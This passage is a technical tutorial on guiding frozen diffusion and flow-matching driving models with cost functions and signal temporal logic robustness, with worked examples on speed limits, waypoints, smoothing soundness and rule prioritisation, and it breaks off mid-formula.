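# Steering a pretrained generative driving model at inference time with cost functions and temporal-logic rules

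## How a generative driving model samples a trajectory, and how a cost can change the sample

A generative driving model is a neural network trained on recordings of human driving. Given the road and the recent movement of surrounding traffic, it generates trajectories that a vehicle might plausibly follow over the next few seconds. Engineers use such models to fill simulators with realistic traffic and to plan the motion of automated vehicles. The model reproduces the driving in its training data, but developers often need something narrower, such as a simulated car that cuts in sharply ahead of the vehicle under test, or a plan that keeps further from the road edge on a narrow street. Retraining the network for each request takes data and computing time.

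Guidance steers a trained model without retraining it. The developer writes the request as a cost, a number computed from the trajectory that gets lower as the trajectory better meets the request. At each sampling step, the gradient of this cost nudges the trajectory, while the network's weights stay fixed. The model is therefore called frozen. The request acts as a soft constraint, which means that guidance makes violations rarer but a sample may still contain one.

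### What goes in and what comes out

*Guided Conditional Diffusion for Controllable Traffic Simulation* (Zhong, Rempe and colleagues, 2022) describes CTG (controllable traffic generation), an early system for simulating traffic. For each vehicle, CTG's network receives a local map and the recent positions, speeds and headings of that vehicle and its neighbours. It outputs an acceleration and a turning rate for every future time step. A simple motion model converts these controls into positions, so the vehicle cannot jump sideways whatever the controls are. CTG generates each vehicle's trajectory separately, whereas other models generate the trajectories of all vehicles in a scene together.

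Models that run on board a vehicle take different inputs but produce the same kind of output. *GuidedWAM* (Su, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) steers networks that take past camera frames, the vehicle's own status and a navigation command, and return a plan for that one vehicle.

These models generate all the time steps of a trajectory at once. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) explain that Diffuser, their model for planning robot motion, works this way because a decision now can depend on where the trajectory must end, so generating steps strictly from first to last does not suit planning. This also makes guidance easier, because a rule about the whole trajectory, such as "stop within five seconds", can be applied to a whole trajectory from the first sampling step.

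A vehicle rarely follows a sampled trajectory to its end. CTG executes the first few actions, observes the new situation and samples again. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions affect its later inputs in this way. An open-loop test scores the model's output without letting it affect later inputs, which takes fewer resources but does not capture how small errors compound. Su and colleagues state that their evaluation is open-loop.

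### Sampling by removing noise

Diffusion models start from a procedure that destroys data. Write x₀ for a recorded trajectory and ε for Gaussian noise of the same size. The noisy trajectory at noise level t is

xₜ = aₜ x₀ + bₜ ε,

where aₜ falls from 1 towards 0 and bₜ rises from 0 towards 1 as t goes from 0 to 1. In training, the program picks a recorded trajectory, a noise level and some noise at random, forms xₜ, and adjusts the network to recover what went in. CTG's network predicts x₀. The image models of Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, predict ε, which amounts to the same thing, because xₜ and either quantity together determine the other.

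The training loss is a squared error, and the prediction that minimises a squared error is a mean. Partway through sampling, then, an ideally trained network gives the mean of all the finished trajectories that could lie behind xₜ:

m(xₜ) = E[x₀ | xₜ].

This clean estimate is close to the final sampled trajectory when little noise remains. When xₜ is nearly all noise, the estimate is an average over very different futures and may resemble none of them.

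Sampling runs the procedure backwards:

1. The sampler draws pure noise.
2. The network receives the noisy trajectory, the noise level and the scene, and returns a clean estimate.
3. From the clean estimate and the current noisy trajectory, the sampler computes the mean μ of a slightly less noisy trajectory. The noise schedule fixes the weights of this mix.
4. The sampler draws the next trajectory from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, then returns to step 2 at the lower noise level.

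CTG repeats this loop 100 times for each trajectory. Two runs from different starting noise give two different trajectories, and over many runs the samples should follow the distribution of the recorded driving, p(x₀). (Every distribution here is conditional on the scene, which the notation leaves out.)

The score is the gradient of the log-density of noisy trajectories, ∇ log pₜ(xₜ), and it points towards more probable noisy trajectories. It equals the expected noise divided by −bₜ, so we can compute it directly from the output of a network that predicts noise. Guidance is easiest to derive as a change to the score.

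### Flow matching

Many recent driving models use flow matching, which replaces the random steps with a smooth movement. The usual choice is aₜ = 1 − t and bₜ = t, a straight line between a recorded trajectory and a draw of noise. Along that line the velocity is ε − x₀. Many such lines cross at any given xₜ, and the network learns their average:

u(xₜ, t) = E[ε − x₀ | xₜ].

To sample, the program starts from noise at t = 1 and takes small steps against this velocity, x ← x − Δt · u, until t reaches 0. (Much of the literature, *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) included, counts time the other way, with noise at 0 and data at 1.)

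Nobody can compute the average velocity directly, so it cannot serve as a training target. *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022) showed how to train on velocities towards individual data points instead. Each of these has a simple formula, and averaging them with the right weights yields exactly the field that carries the noise distribution onto the data. Training on the individual velocities has the same optimum as training on the average. Flow matching is attractive in practice because it can sample quickly. Straighter paths need fewer steps for accurate integration, and each basic step requires one evaluation of the network, as *StocBench* (2026), a benchmark for generative models of random dynamics, explains.

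For the purposes of guidance the two families are close relatives. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Guidance of Flow Matching*, note that flow matching from Gaussian noise, with noise and data paired independently, is equivalent to a diffusion model apart from small differences in the noise schedule. The clean estimate is m(xₜ) = xₜ − t·u, and the score and the velocity determine each other:

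u = −(xₜ + t ∇ log pₜ(xₜ)) / (1 − t).

Adding a term to the score therefore adds −t/(1 − t) times that term to the velocity, so the same derivation works for both samplers. Flow matching with other pairings or other kinds of starting noise needs Feng and colleagues' more general treatment.

### The distribution that guidance aims at

Let C(x₀) be the cost of a finished trajectory. Guidance aims to draw samples from

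p_γ(x₀) ∝ p(x₀) · exp(−γ C(x₀)),

the model's own distribution with each trajectory reweighted by its cost. The factor γ is the guidance strength in its ideal form. Suppose the frozen model produces two trajectories equally often and their costs differ by 1. After reweighting, the cheaper one is e^γ times as likely, about 2.7 times for γ = 1 and about 55 times for γ = 4. Several costs combine by addition, since multiplying their exponential factors adds the exponents.

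Janner and colleagues write this more generally as p(x₀)·h(x₀), where h can stand for a reward, a goal or an observation. The first factor keeps the trajectory realistic, and the second favours trajectories that fit the request. A planner that only minimised C would choose the lowest-cost trajectory, even if no human driver had ever driven it. With the product, a trajectory that has negligible probability under p stays very unlikely unless its cost is far lower than that of the alternatives. A finite cost can make a trajectory less likely but cannot rule it out, so the guided distribution can still produce anything the frozen model can.

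Suppose the frozen model's speeds on some stretch of road follow a normal distribution with mean 12 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s, and a developer wants traffic at about 8 m/s. With the cost (v − 8)²/2 and γ = 1, the reweighting factor has the shape of a normal curve with mean 8 and variance 1. The product of two normal curves is also normal, and their inverse variances add to 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, so the guided variance is 0.8. The guided mean is the average of 12 and 8 weighted by inverse variance, (12/4 + 8/1)/1.25 = 8.8 m/s.

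Now suppose the car should never exceed 10 m/s. The frozen model exceeds this limit in about 84% of samples, and the exact guided distribution does so in about 9%. Even a perfect sampler would produce that 9% with this cost and guidance strength. With γ = 4, the share falls to roughly 0.014%, but no finite γ brings it to zero.

### Deriving the guided score

The sampler passes through noisy trajectories on its way to a finished one, so it needs to know how the cost of the finished trajectory should alter each noisy step. Bayes' rule supplies the answer. Introduce an imaginary event G, "the request is met", and let its probability for a finished trajectory be proportional to exp(−γ C(x₀)). By Bayes' rule,

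p(x₀ | G) ∝ p(x₀) · p(G | x₀) ∝ p(x₀) · exp(−γ C(x₀)),

which is the target p_γ. Sampling from the target is thus the same as sampling from the frozen model conditional on G. The rule holds at every noise level as well:

pₜ(xₜ | G) ∝ pₜ(xₜ) · p(G | xₜ).

A noisy trajectory has no cost of its own. The probability of G given xₜ is an average over the finished trajectories that might lie behind it, E[exp(−γ C(x₀)) | xₜ], up to a constant. Taking logarithms and then the gradient with respect to xₜ removes the constants and leaves the guided score:

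∇ log pₜ(xₜ | G) = ∇ log pₜ(xₜ) + ∇ log E[exp(−γ C(x₀)) | xₜ].

The frozen model already supplies the first term, and the second is the correction. The derivation so far is exact. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the same expression for general losses.

The average inside the correction is hard to compute. Estimating it by brute force would mean finishing many trajectories from the current xₜ at every step, and *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) points out that even one finished sample requires a complete reverse run. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) proves a lower bound for recovering a signal from noisy linear measurements, which implies that no fast method can sample from the exact conditional distribution in general. This worst-case result rules out a fast and exact method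 that works for every cost, but it does not show that any particular driving cost is hard.

Two methods keep the correction exact in the limit. In *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) train an extra network to predict the correction. The prediction converges to the exact value given unlimited data and network capacity, but the method requires the kind of training that guidance was supposed to avoid. Feng and colleagues estimate the average from random samples without further training. They report that the estimate has high variance, which makes the method better suited to costs that vary gently and data with few dimensions. It is poorly suited to vehicle plans, which have two or more dimensions for each time step.

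### Classifier guidance and its descendants

Gradient guidance took its present form in image generation. Dhariwal and Nichol wanted samples of a chosen class, and trained a classifier on noisy images, so that it could estimate the probability of class y at any noise level. Their sampler then shifts the mean of each step:

μ → μ + w Σ ∇ log p(y | xₜ),

where w is an adjustable scale. The shift follows from a first-order expansion. If the log-probability of the class is nearly linear over the small region that one sampling step covers, multiplying the step's normal distribution by that probability moves its centre by Σ times the gradient and leaves its width alone. Because the classifier has seen noisy images in training, it estimates p(y | xₜ) directly and the awkward average never appears. Raising w made the images fit their class better and reduced their variety.

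Diffuser, by Janner and colleagues, applied the method to trajectories. It uses the gradient of a second network, trained to predict the total reward of a noisy trajectory, in place of the classifier's. CTG, by Zhong and colleagues, guides traffic trajectories without a second network. Its costs are formulas derived from driving rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about behaviour over time. CTG evaluates these costs at μ, the still noisy mean of the next step.

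Classifier-free guidance has a similar name and solves a different problem. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, supply the condition y to the network during training and drop it at random in some of the examples, so that one network learns to predict the noise both with y and without it. At sampling time they combine the two predictions and exaggerate the difference:

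(1 + w) ε̂(xₜ, y) − w ε̂(xₜ).

Classifier-free guidance uses neither a classifier nor a cost gradient. A good reason to avoid a classifier is that following its gradient resembles an adversarial attack, in which small changes to an image raise the classifier's confidence without making the image any more like the class. However, the condition y must be present in the training data. Classifier-free guidance can make a driving model trained with navigation commands follow "turn left" more firmly, but it can't enforce a temporary speed limit that appeared in no training example. A cost gradient still works for such a request.

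### The clean-estimate shortcut and its error

For a hand-written cost and a frozen model, the commonest answer to the intractable average comes from diffusion posterior sampling, which Chung and colleagues introduced for reconstructing images from measurements (2023). It replaces the average over finished trajectories with the cost at the single trajectory the network already provides:

log E[exp(−γ C(x₀)) | xₜ] ≈ −γ C(m(xₜ)).

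The cost function now takes an input that resembles a finished trajectory, and it can be any differentiable formula. Computing its gradient with respect to xₜ requires a backward pass through the network, because m depends on xₜ through the network. The backward pass adds time and memory at every step, and some driving systems omit it.

The shortcut averages the possible futures before applying the cost, whereas the exact term applies the cost to each future and then averages. For example, a car approaching a stopped truck may be able to pass it on either side. Early in sampling, both outcomes are open, so the clean estimate is their mean, a path straight through the truck. This path has a high collision cost, even though every finished trajectory it averages may be safe. The gradient there depends on small asymmetries and carries little information about which way the car should go.

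Feng and colleagues bound the error. It is small when the cost varies gently or when xₜ almost determines the finished trajectory, as it does near the end of sampling. Large errors therefore occur mainly at high noise, when the trajectory's overall shape is not yet determined.

Shen and colleagues deny that the shortcut approximates the exact term at all. They explain its success as ordinary optimisation, in which each gradient step lowers the cost unless the sampler's own updates cancel the reduction. At low noise, they argue, those updates are too small to do so. In their image experiments, the loss oscillated at first and then dropped quickly. In some failed runs, the loss was low but the picture was still wrong, which they attribute to adversarial gradients. This failure is probably less likely with a simple formula for speed than with an image classifier, but it could be common with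 a learned collision predictor.

In the speed example the error has an exact size. Suppose that, given the noisy speed, the finished speed is normal with mean m and variance s². Working out the average gives

log E[exp(−γ (v − 8)²/2) | xₜ] = −γ (m − 8)² / (2(1 + γs²)) + constant,

while the shortcut gives −γ (m − 8)²/2. The shortcut's gradient points the right way and is too large by a factor of 1 + γs². For the straight-line path of flow matching, with noise of standard deviation 1 m/s and γ = 1, the factor shrinks as sampling proceeds:

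| Noise level t | Variance s² of the finished speed | Factor by which the shortcut overstates the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4.00 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 3.81 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |

In this example, the early overstatement still affects the finished speeds, even though the last steps are nearly exact. The equations can be solved for a deterministic sampler with very small steps. With the exact correction, the finished speeds have mean 8.8 m/s and standard deviation 0.89 m/s, as they should. With the shortcut at the same strength, the mean is about 6.9 m/s and the standard deviation about 0.27 m/s. At high noise the clean estimate barely responds to the push, so the sampler keeps pushing. By the time the estimate drops below 8 m/s, the remaining corrections are too weak to bring it back. Almost no car exceeds 10 m/s, but the cars drive at nearly the same low speed,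 which the developer did not ask for. A larger γ makes the mismatch worse, and for γ = 4 it reaches a factor of 17 at the highest noise.

In working systems, the strength of the correction therefore seldom matches the derived value. Designers tune it by experiment and often vary it with the noise level. Su and colleagues, for instance, apply the correction only after the noisiest steps.

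## Turning a traffic rule into a differentiable score with signal temporal logic

A cost on a single speed can be written in one line, but most traffic rules also involve time. A driver must stay below the limit along a whole stretch of road, eventually reach the junction, and stop at a stop sign before crossing the line. CTG expresses such rules in signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004. For any STL formula, one can compute a trajectory's robustness, which is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The negative of the robustness can serve as a guidance cost.

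### The grammar

Write s for a finished trajectory and sₖ for the state at time step k. (The subscript counts driving time here, not noise.) Leung, Aréchiga and Pavone (2020), in *Backpropagation through Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, give the grammar in one line:

φ ::= ⊤ | f(s) > c | ¬φ | φ ∧ ψ | φ U[a,b] ψ

The vertical bar means "or". A formula φ can be "true", a comparison of a measured quantity f with a constant c, "not φ", "φ and ψ", or "φ until ψ". Physical quantities enter only through the comparison, which is called a predicate. The quantity f may be the speed, the distance to the kerb or any other differentiable function of the state. "Not", "and" and "until" build longer formulas from shorter ones, to any depth. The interval [a,b] limits when ψ has to come true, in time steps from the present. Without an interval, "until" covers the rest of the trajectory.

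Four other operators are abbreviations. "φ or ψ", written φ ∨ ψ, stands for ¬(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ), and "φ implies ψ", written φ ⇒ ψ, stands for ¬φ ∨ ψ. "Eventually φ", written ◊φ, stands for "true until φ". "Always φ", written □φ, stands for ¬◊¬φ, which means φ never fails. Only "until", "eventually" and "always" concern time; the others are ordinary logical connectives. Spatial relations must be expressed in the predicates unless the logic is extended with spatial operators.

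### Robustness

The definition of robustness has one rule for each kind of formula in the grammar. Let ρ(φ, k) be the robustness of φ on the trajectory from step k onward.

| Formula | Read aloud | Robustness at step k |
|---|---|---|
| f > c | "f is above c" | f(sₖ) − c |
| ¬φ | "not φ" | −ρ(φ, k) |
| φ ∧ ψ | "φ and ψ" | the smaller of ρ(φ, k) and ρ(ψ, k) |
| φ ∨ ψ | "φ or ψ" | the larger of ρ(φ, k) and ρ(ψ, k) |
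| φ ⇒ ψ | "φ implies ψ" | the larger of −ρ(φ, k) and ρ(ψ, k) |
| □[a,b] φ | "always φ" | minimum of ρ(φ, j) for j from k+a to k+b |
| ◊[a,b] φ | "eventually φ" | maximum of ρ(φ, j) for j from k+a to k+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | "φ until ψ" | maximum, for j from k+a to k+b, of min( ρ(ψ, j), minimum of ρ(φ, i) for i from k to j ) |

The score for "and" and "always" is the minimum of the scores of their parts, because every part must hold. "Or" and "eventually" use the maximum, since only one part has to hold. "Until" uses both. For each candidate moment j, the inner minimum measures whether ψ holds at j and φ has held up to j, and the outer maximum takes the best score across all candidates.

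### A speed limit, a waypoint and a stop sign

With one time step per second, a speed limit of 15 m/s is

□ (v < 15),

"always, the speed is below 15". Its robustness is 15 minus the highest speed on the trajectory. A waypoint with a deadline is

◊[0,8] (d < 2),

A waypoint rule can be written as "eventually, within eight seconds, the distance to the waypoint is below 2 metres". Its robustness is 2 minus the smallest distance in those eight seconds, so a car that gets no closer than 5 metres scores −3. In CTG, Zhong and colleagues write both rules in much the same way, with one copy for each vehicle joined by "and". Their waypoint rule has no deadline, which avoids the question of how to interpret a deadline when the planner keeps replanning.

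The stop sign is harder. For one car, the formula that Zhong and colleagues print is

□ ( in ⇒ ◊ □[0,m] (in ∧ stopped) ),

"always, if the car is in the stop region, then eventually there comes a period of m time steps during which it is in the region and stopped". Taken literally, this formula is false for a driver who obeys the sign. After the stop, the car rolls forward and is still inside the region for a moment. No further stop follows, so the implication fails at those time steps. "Until" expresses the rule better:

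( before U □[0,m] (in ∧ stopped) ) ∨ □ before,

The car stays before the line throughout, or until it begins a stop of m time steps in the region.

The arithmetic of "until" is easiest to follow for a driver who slows down but never quite stops. If one time step below 0.5 m/s counts as a stop, the formula is (distance > 0) U (v < 0.5), where distance is measured back from the line.

| Step | Distance before the line (m) | Speed (m/s) | Margin for "stopped" | Worst distance so far | Smaller of the two |
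|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 8 | −7.5 | 11 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 5 | −4.5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| 4 | −2 | 4 | −3.5 | −2 | −3.5 |
| 5 | −7.5 | 7 | −6.5 | −7.5 | −7.5 |

The robustness is the largest entry in the last column, −1.5. One metre before the line, the car was still moving 1.5 m/s too fast to count as stopped. The calculation compares metres with metres per second, so changing the units can change which margin is worst. Designers therefore have to scale the predicates relative to one another.

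### Which time step receives the gradient

Suppose a sampled trajectory has speeds of 12, 14, 16, 13 and 11 m/s and the rule is "always below 15". The margins are 3, 1, −1, 2 and 4, and the robustness is their minimum, −1. A small change in any speed other than the third leaves this minimum unchanged. The gradient is therefore zero at four of the five time steps, and guidance pushes only on the third speed.

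The push is in the right direction but affects very little of the trajectory. Once the third speed drops below 14, the second becomes the worst and receives the whole gradient. If a model outputs positions directly, such a push can distort the path at one point. The problem is milder for a model like CTG, which outputs accelerations, because the speed at the third step depends on every acceleration before it, so the gradient reaches them all.

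The usual remedy replaces the minimum with a smooth function of all the margins. The log-sum-exp soft minimum is

softmin(m₁, …, mₙ) = −(1/β) log( e^(−βm₁) + … + e^(−βmₙ) ).

β is called a temperature in the literature, although a higher β makes the function sharper and closer to the true minimum. With β = 1, the function's value for the five margins is −1.19, and every time step receives some of the gradient.

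| Step | Speed (m/s) | Margin | Share of gradient, exact minimum | Share of gradient, soft minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 14 | 1 | 0 | 11% |
| 3 | 16 | −1 | 100% | 83% |
| 4 | 13 | 2 | 0 | 4% |
| 5 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0.6% |

Leung and colleagues also propose an "integral" operator, which spreads the gradient more widely by replacing the minimum with a weighted sum of the margins over the interval. For the five speeds, the unweighted average margin is +1.8, even though the car broke the limit. The operator therefore suits requirements that a vehicle may meet on average, but it cannot replace "always".

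### When the smoothed score has the wrong sign

For "eventually", the matching soft maximum is (1/β) log( e^(βm₁) + … + e^(βmₙ) ). Suppose a car never reaches its waypoint, and the margins at three time steps are −0.3, −0.2 and −0.4. The true robustness is their maximum, −0.2. The soft maximum with β = 1 is +0.80, so the smoothed score is positive even though the formula is false.

*Smooth Robustness Measures for Symbolic Control Via Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) calls a smoothed score sound if a positive value always means that the true robustness is positive, and reverse-sound if a negative value always means that the true robustness is negative. The standard smoothing has neither property at any finite β and gains both only as β goes to infinity. The log-sum-exp maximum exceeds the true maximum by at most log(n)/β for n values. *ScanSTL* (2026), a library for evaluating STL in parallel,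 states the same bound. In the waypoint example, the bound is 1.1 and the actual error is 1.0. Raising β to 10 changes the score to −0.16, which has the correct sign, but also concentrates the gradient on fewer time steps.

A safer choice is a smooth function that can only underestimate. The log-sum-exp minimum already has this property. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, pair it with a different maximum, the average of the values weighted by their exponentials:

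softmax(m₁, …, mₙ) = Σ mᵢ e^(βmᵢ) / Σ e^(βmᵢ).

An average can't exceed the largest value, so the whole score is sound. A log-average-exp, which divides the sum inside the logarithm by n, also works. *STLCCP* (2023), an optimisation framework for STL, uses it under the name "mellowmax". *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) gets the same function for two terms by subtracting the worst-case error, log(2)/β, from the log-sum-exp maximum.

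None of these functions is safe in both roles. At β = 1, the two running examples come out as follows:

| Smoothing | "Always below 15" (true value −1) | "Eventually" at the waypoint (true value −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Log-sum-exp | −1.19 | +0.80 |
| Exponentially weighted average | −0.56 | −0.29 |
| Log-average-exp | +0.42 | −0.30 |

With log-average-exp as the minimum, a car that drove at 16 m/s gets a passing score for a 15 m/s limit. The weighted average gives the correct sign in this example, but it also overestimates the minimum. For margins of −0.1 and 3, it gives +0.03. The sound combinations use log-sum-exp for minima and either log-average-exp or the weighted average for maxima. They also require the developer to rewrite the formula so that "not" appears only directly before predicates, because negating an underestimate produces an overestimate.

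The soft minimum is sound but can be too conservative. It lies furthest below the true minimum when all the margins are equal. A car that drives at a steady 12 m/s for 80 time steps obeys the limit of 15 with a margin of 3, yet its smoothed score at β = 1 is about −1.4, so guidance would keep slowing it down. Gilpin and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulated robot that must pass through a narrow tunnel between obstacles. They used β = 10 because a more conservative score would have kept the robot from finding the way through. With the weighted average, the gradient with respect to any value more than 1/β below the average is negative, so moving the car nearer to the waypoint at that time step lowers the score.

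Gilpin and colleagues also optimised robot paths under three smoothed scores and then measured the true robustness. Their sound mixture averaged 0.174. Log-sum-exp, which is unsound, averaged −0.120, meaning violation on average. An older score built from arithmetic and geometric means averaged −5.467. It is sound but not smooth everywhere, and the researchers suspect that the optimiser got stuck in local optima. The test used a small path-planning task and no generative model, and a larger β would bring log-sum-exp closer to the true robustness. Still, the results show that the sign error can affect the final trajectory as well as the reported score.

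*Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) addresses the same problem in learning formulas from data, and proposes a "sparse" softmax that preserves soundness. In guidance, a developer can also use the smoothed score for the gradient and check the finished trajectory with the exact score, since exact minima and maxima take little compute.

### How STLCG and STLCG++ compute the gradient

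STLCG, software by Leung and colleagues, turns a formula into a computation graph, the structure that deep-learning libraries use for automatic differentiation. CTG uses STLCG for guidance. STLCG starts from the formula's parse tree. For "eventually always (φ and ψ)", the tree has "eventually" at the top, then "always", then "and", with the predicates φ and ψ at the bottom. STLCG calculates robustness from the bottom of the tree up. Each operator takes in a robustness trace, which lists the robustness from every time step onwards, and produces another trace. The operators use full traces instead of single numbers because "eventually always" depends on the value of "always" at every possible starting time.

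For the temporal operators, STLCG processes the trace backwards, from the last time step to the first, and stores the values that fall inside the time window. For "eventually, within two steps, the signal is above 0", it outputs the maximum of the stored values at each step, so the signal 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 1 produces 1, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. The last output is the robustness of the whole signal, and it is 1 because the signal's first three values are all 1. "Always" uses the minimum instead. Both operators take one pass, while the time for "until" grows at most with the square of the trajectory's length. STLCG then applies the chain rule back through the computation graph to get a gradient for every state.

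Computing one time step after another is slow on long trajectories. *STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) computes all the steps at once. It copies the trace into a two-dimensional array with one column for each starting time. It then overwrites the entries outside the time window with a very large negative number (positive for a minimum), so that they don't affect the result, and takes the maximum of every column in parallel. On a graphics processor, this cut computing time by about 95% in one software library and 85% in another, for signals of up to 512 time steps. Memory use grows with the square of the signal length and, for "until", with the cube. On an ordinary processor, one version took about nine times as long as STLCG for "until". Planned driving trajectories are usually much shorter than 512 steps, but speed still matters because guidance repeats the calculation at every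 sampling step and for every vehicle.

The order of computation also affects accuracy. STLCG applies the exponentially weighted average step by step, so values that enter early are averaged repeatedly and lose gradient. Kapoor and colleagues avoid this by averaging each window once. Log-sum-exp gives the same result whether it is applied step by step or once per window, so *ScanSTL* can also split a smoothed "eventually" into blocks and process them in parallel. *ScanSTL*'s exact method for "until" relies on an identity between minima and maxima that no longer holds after smoothing. The library therefore offers smoothed "until" only as a reference version, and gives no numerical guarantee for extreme values.

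STLCG++ can also differentiate with respect to the start and end of a time interval by replacing the interval's sharp edges with smooth ones. A planner can then adjust the timing of a requirement along with the trajectory. In one example, the optimiser changed the period that a robot had to spend in a target region from 14–82% of the journey to 37–84%. This is useful when a task is badly specified, but a legal rule normally fixes its timing.

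Both programs need a way to fill in values when a time window extends past the end of the trajectory. Repeating the last value amounts to assuming that the car stays as it is, while filling in a large negative number makes "eventually" fail. The rule doesn't determine which to use, and a developer who overlooks this choice may get an unexpected gradient near the end of the plan.

Programming errors can also make a gradient wrong. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) generates its STL code automatically from a formal specification and proves that the smoothed logic is sound and its derivative correct. Its case study is on training a network, but the proofs would apply equally to a guidance cost.

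### From robustness to guided samples

The simplest guidance cost is the negative robustness, C = −ρ. It keeps rewarding a larger margin even after a trajectory has satisfied the rule, so under a speed limit a slower car always has a lower cost. In the earlier example, the frozen model's speeds are normal with mean 12 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s, and the limit is 10 m/s. With guidance strength 1, exact sampling shifts the mean to 8 m/s, and 16% of cars still exceed the limit. With strength 3, the mean falls to zero and traffic comes to a standstill.

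Leung and colleagues use a clipped cost, max(0, m − ρ), where m is the margin the designer wants. Once the trajectory has that margin, both the cost and its gradient are zero. In the speed example with m = 0 and strength 1, the cost has no effect on cars under the limit, but half of all samples still exceed it because the penalty for small violations is small. With m = 2, the penalty starts at 8 m/s and the share falls to 24%. A designer who clips the cost therefore needs a safety margin or a greater strength to compensate.

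Kapoor and colleagues tested STL guidance on a diffusion model that generates trajectories of 80 time steps, using 200 sampling steps and a batch of 128 samples. One formula used "until" to combine two requirements, that the trajectory eventually stay in a first region for ten time steps and that it eventually stay in a second region for five. The other formula joined these requirements with "and", and required the second stay to begin between steps 60 and 80. Guided samples satisfied the first formula 52.34% of the time and the second 62.50% of the time. They report no rate for unguided samples, so it is unclear how much guidance contributed. More than a third of guided samples violated each formula, even though the setting was simple and had no other traffic. Results for STL guidance in traffic come from CTG.

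### Policies that output only actions

Evaluating an STL formula about positions or speeds requires a trajectory of states, but many robot policies generate only actions, such as motor commands. CTG computes states from actions with a known motion model. *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models* (Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja, 2026) uses a learned world model instead. This is a separate network, trained on the same data as the policy, that predicts the next state from the current state and action.

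At each sampling step, the method feeds the current noisy actions through the world model one after another to predict a state trajectory. It computes the formula's robustness on this trajectory and backpropagates through the world model to get the gradient with respect to the actions. It then multiplies this gradient by the guidance strength and adds it to the frozen policy's own step. After sampling, it takes a few more gradient steps on the finished actions.

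The test was a simulated robot arm that picks up a can and drops it into a box. The formula was "always, the can tilts by less than 5 degrees", which some of the human demonstrations violated. Zoellner and colleagues ran 50 trials for each method:

| Method | Average tilt | Task success | Trials that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | 8.51° | 100% | 84% |
| Sampling several plans and picking the best | 8.42° | 98% | 82% |
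| Guidance | 1.93° | 100% | 4% |

Choosing among finished samples barely helped. The paper suggests that gradients can recover behaviour that is rare in the policy's own distribution, whereas selection works only if the policy happens to generate such a sample. The improvement from gradients is large, but it was measured on one task with one simple "always" rule. The published comparison also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra steps after sampling.

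In driving, a known motion model already describes the vehicle's own movement, so a learned world model would be more useful for predicting how other road users react. It would also add a source of error, because guidance can only improve the predicted robustness. If the model wrongly predicts that another driver will yield, a plan may satisfy the formula in the model's prediction but violate it when driven.

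### Combining several rules

A car has to obey many rules at once. STL combines them with "and", which takes the minimum of their robustness values, so the result is positive only if the trajectory satisfies every rule. However, the gradient of the exact minimum comes only from the rule with the lowest value, so the other rules don't affect the guidance until one of them becomes the lowest. Which rule is lowest also depends on how the designer scales metres against metres per second.

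A weighted sum gives every rule a gradient at every step, but it also lets a surplus on one rule make up for a violation of another. For example, margins of +5 and −1 add up to +4, even though the trajectory breaks a rule. Clipping each margin so that only violations count prevents this, because the total cost is then zero only if the trajectory violates nothing. Someone still has to choose the weights, and Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022) object in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* that weights are unintuitive to tune and hard to interpret.

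Neither method can satisfy two rules that contradict each other. At least one margin is negative on every trajectory, so the minimum is negative too. Summing the margins can only change which trajectory scores best. Suppose roadworks impose a limit of 8 m/s while another rule requires at least 10 m/s. At speed v the margins are 8 − v and v − 10, so at least one is negative at every speed.

| Combination | Score | Best speed | Outcome |
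|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(8 − v, v − 10) | 9 m/s | Both rules broken by 1 m/s |
| Equal sum | −2 | None | No gradient, so guidance has no effect |
| Sum with double weight on the limit | 6 − v | As low as possible | Limit kept, minimum speed missed by an ever larger amount |
| Equal sum of clipped violations | −2 between 8 and 10 m/s, lower elsewhere | Anything from 8 to 10 m/s | At least one rule broken |

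The minimum spreads the violation evenly, which is a strange compromise if one rule protects road workers and the other keeps traffic flowing. A priority order settles such conflicts explicitly. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that nuTonomy developed for its self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook measures how badly an outcome violates it, with zero for full compliance. For a speed limit, the measure might be the time spent above the limit multiplied by the largest excess. If the rules form a single ranking, the planner compares outcomes on the top rule first and uses the next rule only to break a tie. With the roadworks limit on top, it would choose exactly 8 m/s. In another example from the paper, a car is going too fast to stop before it reaches an obstacle. It crosses a double line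 because avoiding a collision ranks above staying in lane.

A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked and can place several rules on the same level. Censi and colleagues allow a weighted sum only for rules on the same level, where a trade-off is acceptable. In their view, national regulation based on public debate should ideally set the priorities.

A ranking is not differentiable, so guidance can't use it directly. Veer and colleagues convert one into a formula for STL rules. With N rules in order of importance, and each robustness ρᵢ scaled to lie between −a/2 and a/2 for some a > 2, the reward is

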